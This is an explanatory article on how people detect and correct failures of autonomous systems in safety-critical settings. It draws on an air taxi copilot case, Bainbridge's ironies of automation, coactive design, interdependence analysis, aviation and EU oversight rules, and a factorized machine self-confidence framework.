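# How people and autonomous systems find and correct failures together in safety-critical work

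## What it takes for a person to correct an autonomous system

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, railway signals, infusion pumps and chemical plant shutdown equipment. In many of these systems, machines now do work that people once did by hand, and designers have usually kept a person nearby to step in when the machine makes a mistake. Process plants and airliners have worked this way for decades. Self-driving cars and small electric passenger aircraft use the same arrangement in less orderly surroundings.

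An autonomous agent is a machine that senses, decides and acts towards a goal without step-by-step human command. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes its work as a cycle. The agent senses something, such as air pressure, and uses it to work out a fact it needs, such as its altitude. It then decides what to do and acts, which changes what it senses next. Driverless trains on London's Docklands Light Railway go through this cycle in a controlled setting, where barriers keep people off the tracks and signals keep the trains apart. A street or the air above a city has far fewer such protections, so a person has to handle more unexpected events.

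*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes a software copilot for a simulated tiltrotor air taxi. During landing, the copilot estimates the aircraft's position from three sources: satellite signals (GPS), a laser scanner (lidar) that measures distances to the surroundings, and an inertial unit that adds up the aircraft's accelerations. Among tall buildings, the GPS position becomes inaccurate while the other two still agree. The copilot compares all three, warns the pilot that GPS looks unreliable, and computes a position from the other two. The pilot can agree or disagree, and makes the final decision.

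All of this happened in a flight simulator, with an error generator supplying the false GPS reading. Nobody measured how well pilots coped, so the work provides evidence about a design but hardly any about people. Related ideas are moving closer to real cockpits. Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) describes work with the US Air Force Test Pilot School to evaluate an AI copilot that helps pilots diagnose problems in emergencies.

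### Faults, failures and hazards

Engineers use everyday words for trouble in narrow senses. The standard definitions come from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004. A failure is the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause, known or presumed, of the error. In the air taxi, the buildings that disturb the satellite signal are an external fault, the wrong position in the computer is an error, and the aircraft fails when it starts to follow a path to the wrong place. (Many engineers stretch "fault" to cover the wrong internal state too, and keep "failure" for behaviour. Little goes wrong if one does the same.)

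The distinction matters for correction because many errors never become failures. A fault can lie dormant for years, and a wrong value can stay in memory without affecting the controls. The copilot compares sensors to try to catch the wrong position before the aircraft acts on it.

A hazard is a later step toward harm. Thomas (2013), in teaching slides on a method of hazard analysis, defines it as a system state that will lead to an accident under the worst surrounding conditions. An air taxi descending half a block from its landing pad is in a hazardous state whether or not a crane is there. A system can enter such a state even when every part is working. Leveson (2013), introducing the same method, stresses that many causes of accidents involve no component failure.

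So it helps to keep three situations apart:

- A component breaks. The laser scanner stops sending data, for example.
- The system works as designed but outside its operational design domain, the stated conditions of weather, place, speed and so on for which its designers built it.
- The system misjudges a situation inside that domain. All the parts work, the conditions are ordinary, and the machine still takes a shadow for an obstacle or trusts the wrong sensor.

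The person's task depends on the kind of failure. A dead component is often obvious, or at least a simple self-test can find it. When the system is outside its design domain, the person may see the trouble (fog, a flooded road) before the machine detects any. A misjudgement inside the domain is probably the hardest of the three to notice, since every status light can be green and the only sign of trouble is that the machine interprets the situation differently from the person.

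The air taxi does not fit neatly into any one of them. Its receiver is not broken. If the designers assumed open sky, landing between towers takes it outside the domain. If they listed city landings as normal, a copilot that kept trusting GPS there would be misjudging a situation within the domain. The classification therefore depends on what someone wrote down beforehand. Even so, under Avižienis and colleagues' definition, a service also fails when it follows a specification that described the job inadequately.

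### The person's role and the machine's

"Operator" covers people in very different positions. A pilot or driver on board can look out of the window, feel the machine move and reach the controls. Someone who supervises several machines at once must divide attention among displays and may first have to work out which machine is in trouble. A remote assistant answers a vehicle's request for help, perhaps by confirming that it may pass a parked lorry, while the vehicle keeps steering itself. A test driver sits in an unfinished vehicle to catch the mistakes its developers expect it to make.

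Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, a mostly NASA team, note in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (May 2025) that displays for a person supervising several machines must keep that person informed and busy enough to respond quickly, but not so busy that performance drops. A display that suits a pilot with one aircraft may not suit a supervisor with ten.

The machine's role also varies. People often call it a teammate, and Neogi and colleagues set two conditions for that term. The machine must be independent, with some freedom to act and decide for itself as it performs its part. It must also be interdependent with the rest of the team, meaning that each side's work depends on the other's, or that the team's outcome has consequences for each member. A machine that only carries out orders is still a tool, however complicated it is inside.

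The air taxi copilot only partly meets these conditions. It compares sensors and raises warnings on its own initiative, and the pilot relies on it to do so, which makes the two interdependent. But its independence is limited, because in the 2021 design it cannot change the sensor in use until the pilot agrees. Neogi and colleagues expect more of a full teammate, including the ability to learn from what happens, and they hold that current systems fall short of this. They base that judgement on a 2021 National Academies report, so it may be out of date. Calling a system a teammate has practical consequences, because US airworthiness rules require equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene. Neogi and colleagues observe that these rules implicitly treat the aircraft as the tool of a pilot who is responsible for its safety.

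### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic argument against automating as much as possible and leaving the rest to a person. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. A designer who regards operators as unreliable automates whatever can be automated, which leaves operators with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, many of them are hard, and often nobody has thought about how to help operators do them.

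Automation also takes away the practice operators need to control a process by hand. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become more like a novice and not discover this until an emergency. It is then hard for the operator to tell whether the problem is a fault in the process or their own last adjustment.

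Knowledge decays too. Bainbridge distinguished long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves from knowledge of its current state. Long-term knowledge develops through use, and people retrieve it more easily the more often they use it. Knowledge of the current state takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A person who suddenly takes over from an automatic system doesn't have that time and must make decisions with very little information.

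Bainbridge thought monitoring was the most paradoxical part of the operator's job. She cited vigilance experiments from 1950 for the claim that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is faulty. Owners install a computer because it can decide faster than a person and use more information, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Good automatic control can also hide a developing failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

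She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and inexpensive. A failure that runs its course within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. For slower failures she recommended practice, either at the real controls for a short period in each shift or on a simulator. She therefore ended with the irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the largest investment in training.

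*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, with no new experiment. Its claim about monitoring also needs some care, because Neogi and colleagues point out that a much-cited 1951 report by the psychologist Paul Fitts and others called people poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general. Some of the weakness may therefore come from the task the designer set. There is also a good case for keeping people involved. Neogi and colleagues cite a review of major aviation incidents in which pilots had averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions posed a threat in 55% of those events, and in over 45% of these cases no checklist or procedure existed for the malfunction. We cannot tell from a sample of rescues how often pilots fail, but these incidents show that pilots can handle malfunctions for which no procedure had been written.

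### Authority and responsibility

The difficulties Bainbridge described become worse when a machine has the authority to act but a person is responsible for the outcome, which Neogi and colleagues call an authority-responsibility mismatch. Their example is an automatic hover mode for electric aircraft that can fly on their wings or hang from their rotors. These aircraft can be hard to control as they change from wings to rotors, so designers have proposed that the automation take over during the change. In one variant, the mode engages by itself below a certain ground speed. The pilot is still responsible for the landing, despite not having ordered the change and perhaps not having a clear picture of what the aircraft will do next.

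A person who is responsible for what another agent does has a duty to monitor it, because they can meet that responsibility only by knowing what the agent is doing and being ready to overrule it. Monitoring adds to the person's other work and requires information that the system has to supply. It is also easy to neglect, because delaying an ordinary task has immediate consequences, while a skipped check usually goes unnoticed as long as nothing goes wrong. Even diligent checking has limits. In a simulated drone-delivery service that Neogi and colleagues describe, no form of monitoring detected a weakened battery perfectly.

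The air taxi's designers introduced such a mismatch between authority and responsibility as they improved the aircraft. In the 2021 version, the active sensor could change only if the pilot agreed, so the pilot had both authority over that choice and responsibility for it. In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) allowed for errors in any of the three sensors. They let the copilot switch to a reliable one by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds and the error falls in a set safety range. They also state that the pilot retains ultimate authority over final decisions. But a pilot who spends those five seconds talking to air traffic control is responsible for a choice the copilot made, and has to check it afterwards.

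### The steps of a correction

To correct an autonomous system, someone has to foresee the kind of failure that may occur, notice when it does, diagnose it well enough to respond, choose a response and carry it out. The system then has to reach a safe state before harm occurs. Person and machine can share these steps in many ways, but the steps depend on each other, and the correction fails if any one of them fails. As an invented example, suppose each of the five steps after foresight succeeds 95% of the time, provided the one before it did. The whole correction then succeeds about 77% of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), so a team that is good at every step would still fail in nearly a quarter of its corrections.

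For the air taxi pilot, foresight means knowing before the approach that tall buildings can make a satellite position inaccurate. A pilot who doesn't know this may still recover, but surprise will delay the response by seconds that may be critical.

The copilot is mainly responsible for noticing sensor errors. It counts a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is within a set horizontal and vertical distance of the position reported by at least one other sensor. The permitted distance depends on height above the ground. If GPS fails this test, the copilot warns the pilot. The 2025 version always warns about errors in the safety range and never about errors in the normal range. For errors in between, it learns from the pilot's past responses whether to warn. This should spare the pilot some nuisance warnings, but a pilot who has often dismissed medium-sized errors may not be warned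 about the next one.

The next step is to diagnose which sensor is wrong. The copilot bases its answer on which sensors agree, so if two went wrong in the same direction, it would recommend against the one that was right. The pilot can at least check whether the recommended position fits the streets below, using the view outside and the display, which marks all three positions on a map and gives the discrepancy in terms such as "within a building", "a block" or "across town".

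The pilot must next decide whether to accept the recommended sensor, reject the warning or break off the landing. Breaking off requires less diagnosis because the pilot can climb away without knowing which sensor is at fault, provided the path is clear. Bhattacharyya and colleagues built a second scenario around this choice, in which a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad. The pilot notices the vehicle, and the copilot then proposes other landing sites, with reasons.

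The person may only have to press "agree", but this step can fail too. Under the 2021 rules, the aircraft keeps flying on the bad sensor if the pilot doesn't respond. When Ganeriwala and colleagues included an unresponsive pilot in their formal model, the model violated a safety requirement in this way, even though a reliable sensor was available. The five-second rule addresses a pilot's failure to respond, but it would also let the system act on a wrong diagnosis without the pilot's consent. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of research workshops, makes the broader point that coordination between a system and its operator can itself introduce failures with safety-critical consequences.

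Even a correct action has to take effect in time. Neogi and colleagues name three things a pilot needs in order to intervene, namely time, awareness of the situation and skill, and they doubt that a safety analysis can rely on the pilot where any of them is missing. If the low-level control of an eight-rotor aircraft fails outright, there may be nothing the pilot can do. Elsewhere the condition is a sum:

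t(notice) + t(diagnose) + t(choose) + t(act) + t(recover) < t(harm)

Here t(recover) is the time the aircraft itself needs to respond, and t(harm) is the time from the start of the failure to the harm. Suppose the air taxi is 20 seconds from striking a building. The warning takes 4 seconds to reach the pilot, who then takes 8 seconds to compare the map with the view, 3 to choose to climb away and 1 to move the controls, for a total of 16 seconds. If the aircraft then needs 6 seconds to stop descending and clear the roof, the total is 22 seconds, and it hits the building even though every decision was right.

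## What the system must show and what the person must be able to do

The air taxi pilot in the last example used 12 of the 20 available seconds before knowing which position source was wrong. A better display might have saved some of that time, and so might knowing beforehand how the copilot would respond. Neither would have helped a pilot who had no control for breaking off the landing. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) sets out a method for finding such needs task by task while the machine is still being designed. It groups them under three properties: observability, predictability and directability.

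### Observability, predictability and directability

A team member is observable if the others can see the relevant parts of its status and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. It is predictable if the others can reasonably rely on its actions when they plan their own. It is directable if it can direct the behaviour of others and be directed by them. Direction includes commands and gentler influences, such as a suggestion or a warning meant to change what someone does.

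All three properties apply to both the person and the system. The pilot needs to see which sensor the copilot is using, and the copilot needs some sign that the pilot has read its warning. The right amount of each property depends on the task. Johnson and colleagues tell designers to provide enough of each to support the teamwork they have chosen, and warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

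The properties are easiest to tell apart where one is missing. An autopilot flying with ice on one wing lacks observability. The ice reduces that wing's lift, and the autopilot compensates. The crew can foresee that it will hold the wings level, and they can disconnect it. But it compensates invisibly, which is the danger that Bainbridge saw in good automatic control. As Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, point out, the crew may not learn of the trouble until the autopilot is near its limit, and may then take over unprepared. (By that time predictability has gone too, because nobody could foresee when the autopilot would run out of room to compensate.)

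The pilot cannot easily predict whether the 2025 version of the air taxi copilot will warn about a medium-sized position error, because the copilot adjusts its warnings to the pilot's past responses. The pilot can still see all three positions on the map and makes the final choice of sensor. Klein and colleagues anticipated this problem, arguing that the more a system adapts to its operator's way of working, the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt to the system.

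An example of directability comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. Remote operators guided a simulated humanoid robot through jobs such as picking up a hose and attaching it to a tap. Johnson and colleagues' team first automated the grasp with a script, a recording of a successful attempt that the robot replayed. This often failed because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip. The team then let the operator step through the script and see each movement before the robot made it. This provided observability and predictability, but if the hand was in the wrong place, the operator could only abort and record a new script. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

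The operators used these controls heavily. Over five runs of the hose task, they averaged ten scripts and seven corrections per run, and only half of the scripts ran without intervention. Eight of the 50 scripts still failed, and the team recovered from all eight. It won the competition with 52 points out of 60, against 39 for the runner-up. However, Johnson and colleagues were describing their own entry, and nobody ran the same robot without these features for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the 13-point lead came from the design method. The results do show that a person could correct many of a brittle robot's failures, given 30 minutes per attempt and a robot that could fall over without hurting anyone.

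### Transparency, explainability and trust

Designers often ask for "transparency" when they want some mixture of these properties. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), written mainly at the non-profit research organisation MITRE, uses the word in defining both observability and predictability. Transparency in this sense covers what the machine is doing now and what it plans to do next. It does not cover control, so people may see that a transparent machine is about to crash and still be unable to stop it.

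The guide is also slightly inconsistent about how observability and predictability relate. It describes predictability in one place as a forward-looking extension of observability and in another as a subset of it. Keeping them separate is more useful in practice because either can fail without the other. For example, a pilot may read every value on the display correctly and still be surprised by what the copilot does next.

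Explainability is a system's ability to give reasons for its output. It helps mostly with diagnosis, a later step in correcting a failure. A system can be predictable without it, as a simple thermostat is. Explainability also doesn't guarantee that people can control the system, which may explain its choice of sensor but give the pilot no way to reject it.

Trust is a state of the person, so engineers cannot build it into the system. A pilot may trust a copilot that shows nothing, especially after a few hundred uneventful flights. A survey in which pilots report high trust is therefore poor evidence that a copilot is observable or predictable. For this reason, McDermott and colleagues ask designers to aim for *appropriate* trust rather than greater trust, meaning that the operator knows when to rely on the system and when to watch it more closely.

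### Interdependence analysis

Johnson and colleagues work out which properties a task needs by starting with each party's capacity, which is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources required to perform an activity competently alone. A party that lacks a required capacity depends on another party for it. This dependency is "hard" if the job cannot go ahead without help, and "soft" if help would only improve the work, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain.

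Help creates new needs. A blind person who gets a guide dog now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a copilot that warns of sensor errors creates a need for the pilot to answer the warnings.

The method, interdependence analysis, fills in a table as follows:

1. The analyst splits the task into subtasks, as in ordinary task analysis.
2. For each subtask, the analyst lists the capacities it takes, such as sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting.
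3. The analyst lists the possible ways to divide the work, with one party performing each subtask and others supporting, and then considers the roles reversed.
4. The analyst rates each performer by colour. Green means that the performer can do the job, yellow that it is not fully reliable, orange that it has some capacity but too little, and red that it has none.
5. The analyst rates each supporter on a different scale. Red means that it cannot help, orange that its help is essential, yellow that its help would improve reliability, and green that its help would improve efficiency.
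6. The designers choose which kinds of support to build. For each one, they work out who must see what, who must be able to foresee what, and who must be able to change what.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate the last step with a mobile robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. The robot could steer around obstacles but sometimes misjudged whether it could drive over one. For a person to help with that judgment, the person had to see the obstacle (observability), the robot had to ask reliably before going ahead (predictability), and the answer had to change what the robot did (directability). Fong met these needs with a handheld screen that showed a picture and a yes-or-no question. If no answer came in time, the robot decided on its own, much as the 2025 copilot does after five seconds.

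The table below applies the method to the air taxi, with illustrative ratings. The ratings follow the 2021 design where it determines them, and assume daylight, clear air and no manual switch for selecting a sensor.

| Subtask | Performer | Supporter | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that position sources disagree | Copilot: yellow, because two sources may be wrong together | Pilot: yellow, by comparing the map with the streets | The pilot sees all three positions and the gap between them |
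| Work out which source is wrong | Copilot: yellow, for the same reason | Pilot: yellow | The pilot sees which sources agree, and knows beforehand that the copilot relies on agreement |
| Decide whether to change source | Pilot: yellow, because the pilot may be busy | Copilot: yellow, by recommending a source | The pilot can agree or disagree, and knows what will happen without an answer |
| Change the source | Copilot: green | Pilot: red | The pilot sees which source is now in use |
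| Check that the landing pad is clear | Pilot: green | Copilot: red | The pilot can call off the landing until touchdown, and the copilot registers the command |

Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, read such tables by counting the paths to success. If only one party can do a job and nobody can help, the design has a single point of failure. The air taxi has two. If the copilot's software fails to change the source, the pilot has no other way to do it, and if the pilot overlooks a vehicle on the pad, the copilot will not catch it. A manual selector would fix the first weakness, but the copilot would then have to detect that the pilot had used it. The designers should therefore go through the table again after every such addition.

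Conditions also change the ratings. In fog, the pilot cannot compare the map with the streets, and the yellow ratings in the first two rows turn red. Delay has the same effect. The competition robot's operators worked with a network delay of at least half a second, so they could do very little to help it keep its balance. The team put much of its effort into making the walking software reliable.

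The colours are also judgements, as Nagy and Miller concede, and two analysts may well disagree. A more serious worry is how they propose to use the table. In their setting, US Navy weapons, a function that operates without human involvement can receive a high criticality rating and then needs a thorough code review. Such a review is impractical for machine-learning software, so they look for places to add a person to lower the rating. The table can show that a person has a way to intervene, but it has no column for how often the person would succeed, and a team that wants the lower rating has a strong incentive to assign yellow too readily.

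### When the pilot does not answer

Interdependence analysis begins with a specific task. Designers can also use general accounts of good teamwork, and the air taxi's unanswered warning is a fair test of what each contributes.

The air taxi's designers used crew resource management, the training in cooperation that airlines give to crews of two or more. Bhattacharyya and colleagues took two practices from it. The first is that a crew member who tells another something important waits for an acknowledgement, which became a warning that requires a reply. The second is that the pilot in command listens to the rest of the crew but makes the final decision, which became a rule that the active sensor must not change if the pilot disagrees with the warning. These rules are concrete enough to program, and pilots already know the practices behind them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also cite a survey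 in which most pilots agreed that automation should follow the same practices. But a human copilot who heard no reply would look across the cockpit and ask again, whereas the 2021 copilot was designed to wait for a reply without checking on the pilot.

Klein and colleagues come closer to the missing part. They drew up ten challenges from research on how people coordinate. The first is to enter into a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to work together, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. The others are:

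- to model what the other participants intend and are doing;
- to be predictable;
- to be directable;
- to make one's own status and intentions obvious;
- to interpret the signals that others give;
- to negotiate goals;
- to plan collaboratively;
- to help manage attention;
- to keep down the cost of coordinating.

Johnson and colleagues fold most of these into their three properties, and they say that their article does not directly address the last one.

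The challenge of interpreting signals is the useful one for understanding the unanswered warning. Klein and colleagues describe an Army exercise in which a brigade commander telephoned a staff member to make sure he had seen a change on the shared display, because the display didn't show the commander whether he had. Silence from the air taxi pilot is ambiguous in the same way. The pilot may be busy, may disagree, or may never have seen the warning. The list of challenges identifies this problem but doesn't specify what a designer should build to solve it. Klein and colleagues doubted in 2004 that any machine then foreseeable could fully enter into the kind of compact that people make with each other.

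For MITRE's guide, McDermott and colleagues reviewed the research literature and turned it into many general design requirements, grouped under ten themes. The themes include the three properties as well as directing attention, exploring possible solutions, and common ground, meaning the beliefs and assumptions that a team shares. Several requirements apply to the case of the silent pilot. The system must direct the operator's attention early enough for them to intervene effectively, judge whether it is a good moment to interrupt, and keep itself safe if the operator is absent. To meet these requirements, the designers would have had to decide what the copilot does when the pilot doesn't reply.

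McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the guide's requirements can contradict each other, because they do not all apply to the same system. One requirement is that the machine always be subordinate to the operator, while another is that designers consider giving it final authority over some time-critical decisions. A designer of the air taxi has to choose between these, and the guide recommends deciding by interviewing at least three to five people in each role who know the work. McDermott and colleagues also tried a set of evaluation questions on a prototype for controlling several unmanned vehicles. The prototype showed users the planning software's progress on a green bar and described what the software was working on, but a vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed.

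### From a vague requirement to one that can fail a test

An engineer can't test the requirement "The system shall be transparent," because no result could show that the system had failed to meet it. McDermott and colleagues use interviews to make such requirements more specific. For a robotic telescope, they start with the general requirement that the operator can redirect the automation's tasks. From this they derive, among other things, a requirement that the operator can redirect the system if it starts to close the dome. An engineer then knows which function to look for, but the requirement still doesn't specify how fast the command must work or how reliably a real operator must succeed in giving it.

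For the air taxi, the time limit follows from the sum in the previous section. Choosing, acting and recovering took 3, 1 and 6 of the 20 seconds there, which leaves 10 for noticing and diagnosing. With a second kept in reserve, the designers might allow 2 seconds for the warning and 7 for the diagnosis:

2 + 7 + 3 + 1 + 6 = 19 < 20

The vague requirement can then become two precise ones (the figures are invented). When the active position source differs from both others by more than the permitted distance, the display shall, within 2 seconds, mark that source as suspect and show all three positions. At least 95% of qualified pilots who have not been told to expect the fault shall identify the suspect source within 7 seconds of the warning.

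An engineer can check the display's 2 seconds with a stopwatch or a log file, but checking the pilots' 95% takes many pilots. If the true success rate is no better than 95%, the chance that *n* pilots in a row all succeed is at most 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 59. The designers therefore need 59 pilots without a failure to claim 95% with the usual 95% confidence, or 93 pilots if one fails. Testing each pilot several times would hardly reduce these numbers, because the fault surprises a pilot only once.

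Predictability needs a different measure. The experimenter can freeze the simulator just after the warning and ask the pilot what the copilot will do if nobody answers. The 2025 version acts in that case, so a pilot who says "nothing" is wrong, even if they read the map well.

Directability can partly be specified as logical rules. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' rule that a "disagree" leaves the sensor unchanged is precise enough for a computer to check against a model of the design. The rule also needs a time limit, because a command that takes effect late may be as bad as none. In their simulation, the copilot repeated some operations because commands took effect after a delay.

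### Whether more information overloads the operator

Showing all this information may overburden the operator. A pilot on final approach already has plenty to look at, and every additional number takes time to read. Klein and colleagues warn that the time and energy spent on signalling and monitoring can easily become excessive, and they want the machine to limit this by conforming to the operator's needs.

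Experiments support the objection less than one might expect. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had participants direct unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommended plans. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions. One display showed only the basic plan, a second added the agent's reasoning, and a third also showed its uncertainty. Participants performed better with the fuller displays, and neither their workload nor their response times increased. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), a review of such experiments by Van de Merwe and colleagues, also found promising effects on awareness and performance without a general increase in workload.

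These results probably apply to a supervisor comparing plans at a desk, but they apply less well to the air taxi pilot, who has a few seconds to respond, is also flying, and may see the failure only once in a career. An agent that is wrong on three missions in eight also keeps people more alert than a good copilot would.

The kind of information a display adds seems to matter more than the amount. The competition robot's operators had a live video view and a three-dimensional model that they could turn to any angle, and they gave 87% of their commands through the model. When the robot grasped the hose, its hand hid the hose from the camera, so the operators could not have checked the grip without the model. Nobody measured their workload, but the extra view let them check what they would otherwise have had to guess.

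McDermott and colleagues recommend displays that a person can scan quickly without doing calculations, and they advise designers to combine scattered data into a single picture. In the air taxi, a single combined position would be the easiest thing to read, but it would hide the disagreement between the sensors, which is the only sign of the failure. Their guide also requires that users be able to inspect the sources behind a result. The air taxi's display allows this and is still easy to scan. Its map shows the three positions separately and states the gap between them in words, so the pilot doesn't have to calculate it.

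### What law and regulators require

Section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness standards is the closest that existing law comes to the three properties. It applies to transport category airplanes, roughly speaking airliners and larger business jets, and to the equipment that pilots use from their normal seats. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR Ch. I* (2024), it requires controls and displays to make the crew aware of the effects of their actions, where safe operation depends on that awareness. Equipment must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way as far as operation is concerned. Its design must also let the crew intervene "in a manner appropriate to the task". The section was still part of the code in August 2026, according to the eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*. European certification rules for large aeroplanes, which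 appear alongside EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, use almost the same words. (EASA is the European Union's aviation safety agency.)

The rule was prompted more by pilots' errors than by machine failures. The US Department of Transportation's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* states that the rule was meant to reduce crew errors that result from design and to let crews detect and manage the errors they do make. The rule sets no time limit or success rate. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives manufacturers guidance on design and ways to show compliance in *AC 25.1302-1* (2013). The air taxi is a small tiltrotor, not a transport category airplane, so such requirements would apply to it only through its own certification terms.

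Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act takes a broader approach. It requires high-risk AI systems to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, and disregard its output or stop it. These requirements cover all three properties, but again the article gives no numbers.

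None of it applies yet. A 2026 amendment moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same date. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, listed in Annex I, the amendment moved the start to 2 August 2028. But the Act leaves aircraft and road vehicles largely to the rules of their own sectors.

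In aviation, EASA guidance classifies AI by how it shares work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, who still makes the decisions. Level 2 is human-AI teaming, which EASA divides into cooperation, where the machine does its allotted part under the person's direction, and collaboration, where the two share an understanding of the situation and can redivide the work as it changes. At Level 3 the machine works with little or no supervision. The 2021 copilot, which recommends a sensor and waits, is probably a Level 1 assistant. The 2025 five-second rule seems to move it to Level 2, because it can now act on a decision that the pilot has not made. The guidance is not itself binding, but it gives applicants an idea of what EASA will ask them to show.

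Many countries apply UN regulations when they approve new models of road vehicle. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers driver assistance that steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires a less familiar kind of observability, in which the car monitors whether the driver is still engaged and issues warnings if not. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Such a system must ask the driver to take over when it reaches its limits, and must bring the car to a minimal risk condition if the driver does not respond. Except in emergencies such as a severe failure, it must give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before it begins to do so.

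## How a system can warn that it is near its limits

A lane-keeping car can give its driver ten seconds to take over only if it detects its limit more than ten seconds before it has to act. Similarly, a warning from the air taxi copilot helps the pilot only while there is still room to climb away. Some warnings depend on competence self-assessment, the system's own estimate of whether it will meet a stated standard on a given task. Others depend on something simpler, and each kind can miss failures that another would catch.

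### What a warning can rest on

Suppose the air taxi is two minutes from a landing pad between tall buildings. Its computer could have any of these grounds for a warning:

- The aircraft is leaving its operational design domain. The wind or the visibility has passed a limit that the designers wrote down.
- One output has become uncertain. The likely error in the estimated position has grown from 2 metres to 25.
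- The whole task will probably fail. The computer simulates the rest of the approach many times, and too many of the simulated landings miss the pad.
- Something surprising has just happened. The aircraft is 15 metres from where the computer predicted it would be by now.

These grounds often lead to different conclusions. On a clear, calm day the aircraft is inside its domain even while the buildings degrade its GPS signal. A large position error hardly matters five kilometres out, so the predicted outcome may still be good. A headwind can make the battery run out before landing even when the computer assigns very high confidence to every reading.

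Domain monitoring is the simplest of these to build, and it can warn early because weather usually changes slowly. Designers need to set the alarm some way inside the limit. If the aircraft may not fly in visibility under 1,500 metres, fog is cutting visibility by 200 metres a minute, and the pilot needs two minutes to take over and divert, the warning has to come at 1,900 metres. But a monitor can only check conditions that somebody listed and a sensor can measure. No sensor directly measures "buildings that reflect satellite signals", so designers would have to use a stand-in, such as building heights from a map.

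*Robot Proficiency Self Assessment Using Assumption Alignment Tracking* (2023) extends the idea from weather and place to the assumptions behind the robot's design. Software checks during the task whether each assumption still holds. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) doubt that designers can list every assumption. A complex robot depends on a huge number of them, and checking them could take more computing than the robot's own decisions. A broken assumption may also not affect the result. Israelsen and colleagues therefore start from the task and assess whether the agent is likely to do it well enough.

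### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence is a framework for agents that plan with a Markov decision process, a model that specifies the possible situations and actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward or penalty for each step. In the running example, a driverless truck delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A supervisor who knows little about the software must decide whether to let the truck go.

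The framework splits the agent's confidence into five factors:

1. Alignment with the user's intent: has the agent turned what the user wants into the right goal?
2. Model and data validity: does the agent's model match the real world?
3. Solver quality: is the method that searches for a plan good enough for this task?
4. Outcome assessment: if the agent follows its plan, are the likely results acceptable?
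5. Past experience: how did the agent, or others like it, do on similar tasks?

In the air taxi, the copilot may look for the fastest landing when the pilot wants the smoothest (intent). It may have a wrong map of the buildings (model) or too little computing time to find a good path (solver). It may have found the best path but still face a gusty approach on which many landings fail (outcome). Or it may have flown to this pad twice before and abandoned the landing both times (experience).

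Israelsen and colleagues work out full calculations for only two of the factors, solver quality and outcome assessment. For solver quality, they compare the agent's planner with a slower planner that they trust. On a road network with 13 junctions, planners that looked six to ten steps ahead did about as well as the trusted one. On a network with 45 junctions, planners that looked seven or ten steps ahead did far worse than the trusted one, which here looked 25 steps ahead. A supervisor who had only seen the truck on the small network would have had no reason to expect this.

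### How outcome assessment works

Outcome assessment starts from a standard that a person sets, such as "arrive by noon". The agent simulates the task many times with its own model and plan, and records by how much each run beats the standard or falls short of it. Let U be the average gain above the standard and L the average shortfall below it. Both averages run over all the simulated runs, so a run that beats the standard counts as zero in L, and a late run counts as zero in U. The score is

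(U − L) / (U + L)

and lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 if every run beats the standard and −1 if every run falls short.

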